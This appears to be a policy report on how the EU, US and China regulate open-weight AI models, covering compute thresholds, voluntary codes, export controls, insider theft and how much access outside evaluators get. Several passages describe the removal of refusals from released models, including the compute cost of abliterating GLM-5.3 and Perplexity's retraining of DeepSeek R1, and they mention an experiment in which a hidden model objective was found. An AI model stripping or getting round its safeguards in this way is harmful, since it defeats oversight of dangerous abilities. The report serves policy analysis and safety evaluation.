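Suppose that a model has several hundred billion weights, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and learns from 30 trillion tokens. Its training takes about

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is below the threshold, so the model would keep the exemption even if it turned out to be very good at hacking. The Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk, but anyone could have downloaded it by then.

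The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Code covers tampering more directly than the Act. Signatories agree to make their safeguards robust against attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. They also agree to test dangerous abilities as thoroughly as a realistic attacker could, and to give their testers the model version with the fewest safeguards.

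A developer that follows the Code therefore can't justify an open release by testing only the finished model with its refusals intact. Since nobody knows how to make refusals withstand a determined attacker, the developer would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The Code also requires developers to protect their weights from outside criminals and insiders. This commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights, because there is nothing left to steal. It also doesn't apply to a model weaker than one anyone can already download.

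### What has the Commission enforced?

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit is small for the number of companies it has to watch, with 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

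The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. Mills (2026) counts more than 30 recipients in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging the Commission to go further, with evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market. According to the letter, the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and the EU should build the capacity to check those declarations. Outside checks matter for tamper resistance because such safeguards have often done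 better in developers' own tests than in later tests by other people.

In September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A developer can comply with a recall of a hosted model by switching it off. For an open model, the Commission could have the files removed from download sites, which would slow their spread but leave every existing copy working.

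Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring a model into compliance if it was on the EU market before 2 August 2025. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, so the later deadline does not apply to it.

### Developers in the United States

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

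The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company should have formed an internal team to monitor model safety, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

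Several signatories, including Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, have published open-weight models, but none of these dated commitments requires anyone to test a copy whose safeguards have been removed. An auditor could run this test if the company agreed. The accord doesn't cover Z.ai, DeepSeek or Moonshot, which publish the open models that worry American officials most.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been binding since January 2026. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The heaviest duties fall on companies that earn over $500 million a year, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but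 allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

California's threshold is ten times the EU's, so the 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP model in the example above falls far below it. The law requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks and whether their safeguards are adequate, but it doesn't require them to tamper with the model before testing it. A developer could comply by testing the model as released.

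Federal officials also test some models before release. NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release* describes the order Trump signed on this in June. Under the resulting framework, a developer can voluntarily give the government a model for up to 30 days. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the framework appears to leave out open-weight models and that officials want models as close to launch-ready as possible. If the government receives only the launch-ready version, the model's refusals may hide what it can do. The framework is not public, which led Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations to complain about "secret, voluntary rules" in Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

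Leaving out open models is odd from a safety point of view, because a test before release is the last chance to stop one. But it fits the wider policy of the administration, whose 2025 action plan encouraged open-weight AI, as Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* explains.

Some proposals would make testing compulsory. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues for mandatory safety tests of every model, whatever its country of origin. A bill by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

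### Developers in China

The Chinese government has not stopped companies from publishing weights, though it could. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as an unresolved tension. China's main regulation on generative AI also gives development and security equal emphasis.

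Webster suggests that officials have allowed the releases partly because open models bring Chinese companies customers and prestige. Officials may also expect American companies, whose models are usually some months ahead, to run into any serious new danger first, which would give Beijing time to stop the next Chinese release. This reasoning is weaker for dangers that tampering creates, because an American company that keeps its weights closed won't find out what thousands of strangers would do with them.

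China's rules are much more developed for AI services offered to its public, especially on political censorship and monitoring. Developers also train political restrictions into the weights, but these are no harder to remove than other refusals. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to discuss subjects censored in China. Webster doubts that dissidents could use open models to threaten the government, because getting online and reaching many people in China involves identity checks and surveillance. Chinese officials can therefore rely on controls outside the model within China, but those controls don't cover foreign users.

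China's policy could still change. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, says that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models.

### Does removing refusals make someone a provider?

Under the AI Act, a model's "provider" bears the duties, and a company that changes somebody else's model can become the provider of a new one. The Commission presumes that it has if the change takes more than one-third of the computation used to train the original. If the company doesn't know that figure, it can use a fixed threshold instead. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives this threshold as one-third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for other models.

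Anthropic's removal of GLM-5.3's refusals took about 2,200 GPU hours. If each processor performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, close to the peak speed of a leading data-centre chip, the total was

2,200 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.9 × 10²¹ operations

This is about 0.24% of the threshold for a systemic-risk model and 24% of the lower threshold, so a person who published the edited model in Europe would not normally become its provider.

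Much heavier tampering would also stay below the limit. At the same speed and $2 per GPU hour, reaching the threshold for a systemic-risk model would cost about $1.9 million, and more in practice because processors rarely run at their peak. Even the attacker OpenAI assumed in its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, with a budget of at least a million dollars, might not count as a provider.

The one-third test works well for the many companies making small, harmless changes, such as the insurer that trains a model on its claims letters. But it treats any change that takes little computation as small, which is a poor assumption for safeguards that someone can remove in days. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the guidelines also allow a case-by-case assessment of whether a change significantly affects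 a model's systemic risk. Removing the refusals from a dangerous model arguably does. However, the Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the guidelines are not legally binding.

A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data. That is reasonable for paperwork, since a company that modifies a model often can't know how the original developer trained it.

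According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content depicting people without their consent. The ban applies to people who fine-tune image models for these purposes, whatever the fine-tuning costs, but regulators must identify them to enforce it.

### Fine-tuning services and hosts

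A developer that lets customers fine-tune its model keeps its duties for that model. If it has signed the Code of Practice, its safeguards must withstand fine-tuning. It can realistically meet this requirement because it can screen the training data and filter the model's answers. Its customers will almost never use enough computation to become providers themselves.

Services that tune other companies' open models are harder for the rules to reach, because they didn't develop the model and a typical tuning job is far too small to make them its provider. The UK AI Security Institute lists customer checks as a useful measure for AI companies, but neither the AI Act's model rules nor California's law requires these services to identify their customers.

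Independent hosts of open models are in a similar position. The AI Act's duties apply when a company first makes a model available in the EU, which the developer has usually done before a host starts offering it. Rounding the weights to save money falls far short of the one-third test. EU rules require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but they don't require hosts to disclose that they have changed the model. A customer who paid for one model and received another would probably have to rely on the contract or on ordinary laws against misleading sales.

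In China, a host that serves the public has to follow the rules on content and monitoring even if somebody else developed the model. These rules regulate hosts more directly, but their main purpose is to control what people can read, and they don't ensure that customers receive the original weights.

### What can export controls reach after publication?

American export controls require a company to get a licence before sending certain goods or technology to foreigners. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department applied them to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, according to *Why Washington's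 AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026).

The order worked immediately because Anthropic ran the models itself. If the weights had been public, a licence requirement would not have stopped anyone who already had a copy. Sherman (2026) points out in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on digital goods have historically worked much worse than controls on physical ones. The US government's one attempt at a general rule on weights, in January 2025, covered only the most powerful models and exempted those with published weights. The Trump administration dropped it that May.

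Controls could in theory stop an American developer before it publishes model weights, but it is unclear whether the US constitution protects weights as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech in case weights qualify.

Governments can still control the hardware. A Commerce Department rule from November 2026 restricts the sale of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The new rules also restrict remote use of advanced chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI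 model rollouts* (2026) reports that the rules, together with OpenAI's and Anthropic's measures against copying of their models, are delaying Chinese models such as GLM-5.5.

Chip controls affect developers of new models more than people who tamper with existing ones. A tamperer can remove GLM-5.3's refusals in less than two weeks with eight processors, which they can rent almost anywhere. Teaching the model a new ability would take more computing power, which the controls might make hard to get.

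### Restrictions on using Chinese models

By late November 2026, the US government had not banned companies from using Chinese open models, but it was considering whether to make them disclose that use on their websites (AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Earlier ideas included limits on government purchases and official security warnings (*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, 2026).

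Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may send to it. The listing did not stop Americans from downloading Zhipu's models. CAISI, part of the same department, downloaded GLM-5.2 to test it.

Congress is considering stricter rules for the federal government. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from using models by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would ban the Pentagon from using models by ten Chinese developers, as well as "derivative models" that others make by fine-tuning or merging those models, rounding their weights or training on their outputs.

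This definition covers far more modifiers than the EU's compute test, because it depends on what a model was derived from rather than how much it was changed. An abliterated copy of GLM-5.3 would count as a derivative, and a copy retrained to be safer might too. Thomson Reuters, for example, uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen that it says it has "substantially retrained" for safety and accuracy. Officials could often recognise a fine-tuned copy by comparing its weights with the original's. They would need other evidence for a model trained only on another model's outputs, because its weights are entirely different.

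Such bans can protect agencies from backdoors and dependence on a foreign supplier, but they do little about misuse. The House report cites break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A ban on purchases by American agencies would not have affected that attacker.

### Insiders and thieves

Criminal law applies to an employee who steals or sabotages a model, as Linwei Ding's conviction for stealing Google's trade secrets shows. It is much less effective against a foreign government's hackers, so most of the other rules are meant to make developers protect their weights.

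Leading companies made similar promises in 2023, when they told the Biden administration that they would invest in safeguards against insider threats to protect unreleased weights, according to Crowell & Moring's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way*. Three years later, Anthropic's security standard still did not cover threats from sophisticated insiders. The AI Act now legally requires adequate cybersecurity for systemic-risk models, and California requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes as well as unauthorised copying.

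The rules differ on when a developer has to report a theft. Signatories of the EU's Code agree to report a serious security breach, including stolen weights, within five days. California's definition of a critical incident covers stolen or altered weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result, so a developer that lost its best model to a foreign government might have nothing to report to the state until that happened.

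Insiders can also expose wrongdoing. The Commission has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers, and California protects employees who report catastrophic risks. These protections matter most if a chief executive orders the sabotage. The accord's independent board committee might also help if it gets information that doesn't pass through the chief executive first.

### How much should outside evaluators see?

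An evaluator who can only send prompts can test the finished service but not what happens when somebody edits the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks audits with full access and careful selection of training data as the two most important tools for open models. It also calls testing after adversarial fine-tuning crucial before an open release. Deeper access helps with closed models too, as it did for the teams that found the hidden objective in Anthropic's 2025 experiment.

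Each extra copy of the weights also gives thieves another chance to steal them. Meta's first Llama model leaked after the company shared it with approved researchers. Even limited access can reveal part of a model. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered an entire layer from each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using information about token probabilities from the public service.

There are several arrangements between sending prompts and receiving a copy.

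| Access | What the evaluator can test | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts to the finished service | Whether its safeguards hold | Little beyond ordinary customer access |
| Prompts to a version without refusals or filters | What the model can do when safeguards fail | Someone misuses the account |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's machines | Whether training brings out dangerous abilities | Someone misuses the tuned model |
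| The evaluator's own code, run on the developer's machines | Edited weights, steered activations and attacks that use gradients | The code sends out part of the model |
| A copy of the weights | Everything about the model itself | Someone steals the copy |

Evaluators can do almost every test described earlier by running their code on the developer's machines, and the developer can limit how much data leaves. At a limit of one gigabyte a day, copying a model the size of GLM-5.2 (1.51 terabytes) would take more than four years, but exporting a table of test scores would take moments.

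The same limit would hinder some research on activations. For gpt-oss-120b, saving the list of activations from each of the 36 layers at two bytes per number takes

36 × 2,880 × 2 = 207,360 bytes per token

so the daily gigabyte would hold only about 4,800 tokens. The evaluator would have to analyse the activations on the developer's machines and take out the results. This works for a planned test, but it is awkward for researchers who don't yet know what they are looking for. An evaluator may also want to hide its test questions from the developer, which an attested machine that neither of them can read would allow.

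For an open-weight release, security is a weak reason to refuse evaluators deep access, because the developer is about to give the weights to everyone. A leak would still matter if the tests were meant to decide whether to publish, but the developer could keep the weights on its own machines until it decides.

The EU has gone furthest in requiring developers to give access to their models. The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, in order to evaluate it, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Signatories of the Code agree to use outside evaluators for systemic-risk models, with some exceptions. In the United States, access still depends largely on agreements. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the government evaluate new models before release.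 Neither the AI Act nor California's law gives academic researchers a general right to study a closed model's internals, so most use open models or whatever access a developer offers.

An audit is useful only if the developer releases the model that the evaluator tested. With an open model, the evaluator can publish a fingerprint of the tested file, and anyone who downloads the weights can check that it matches. This check doesn't verify copies that other people have changed since, so the evaluator has to test such changes before the release.
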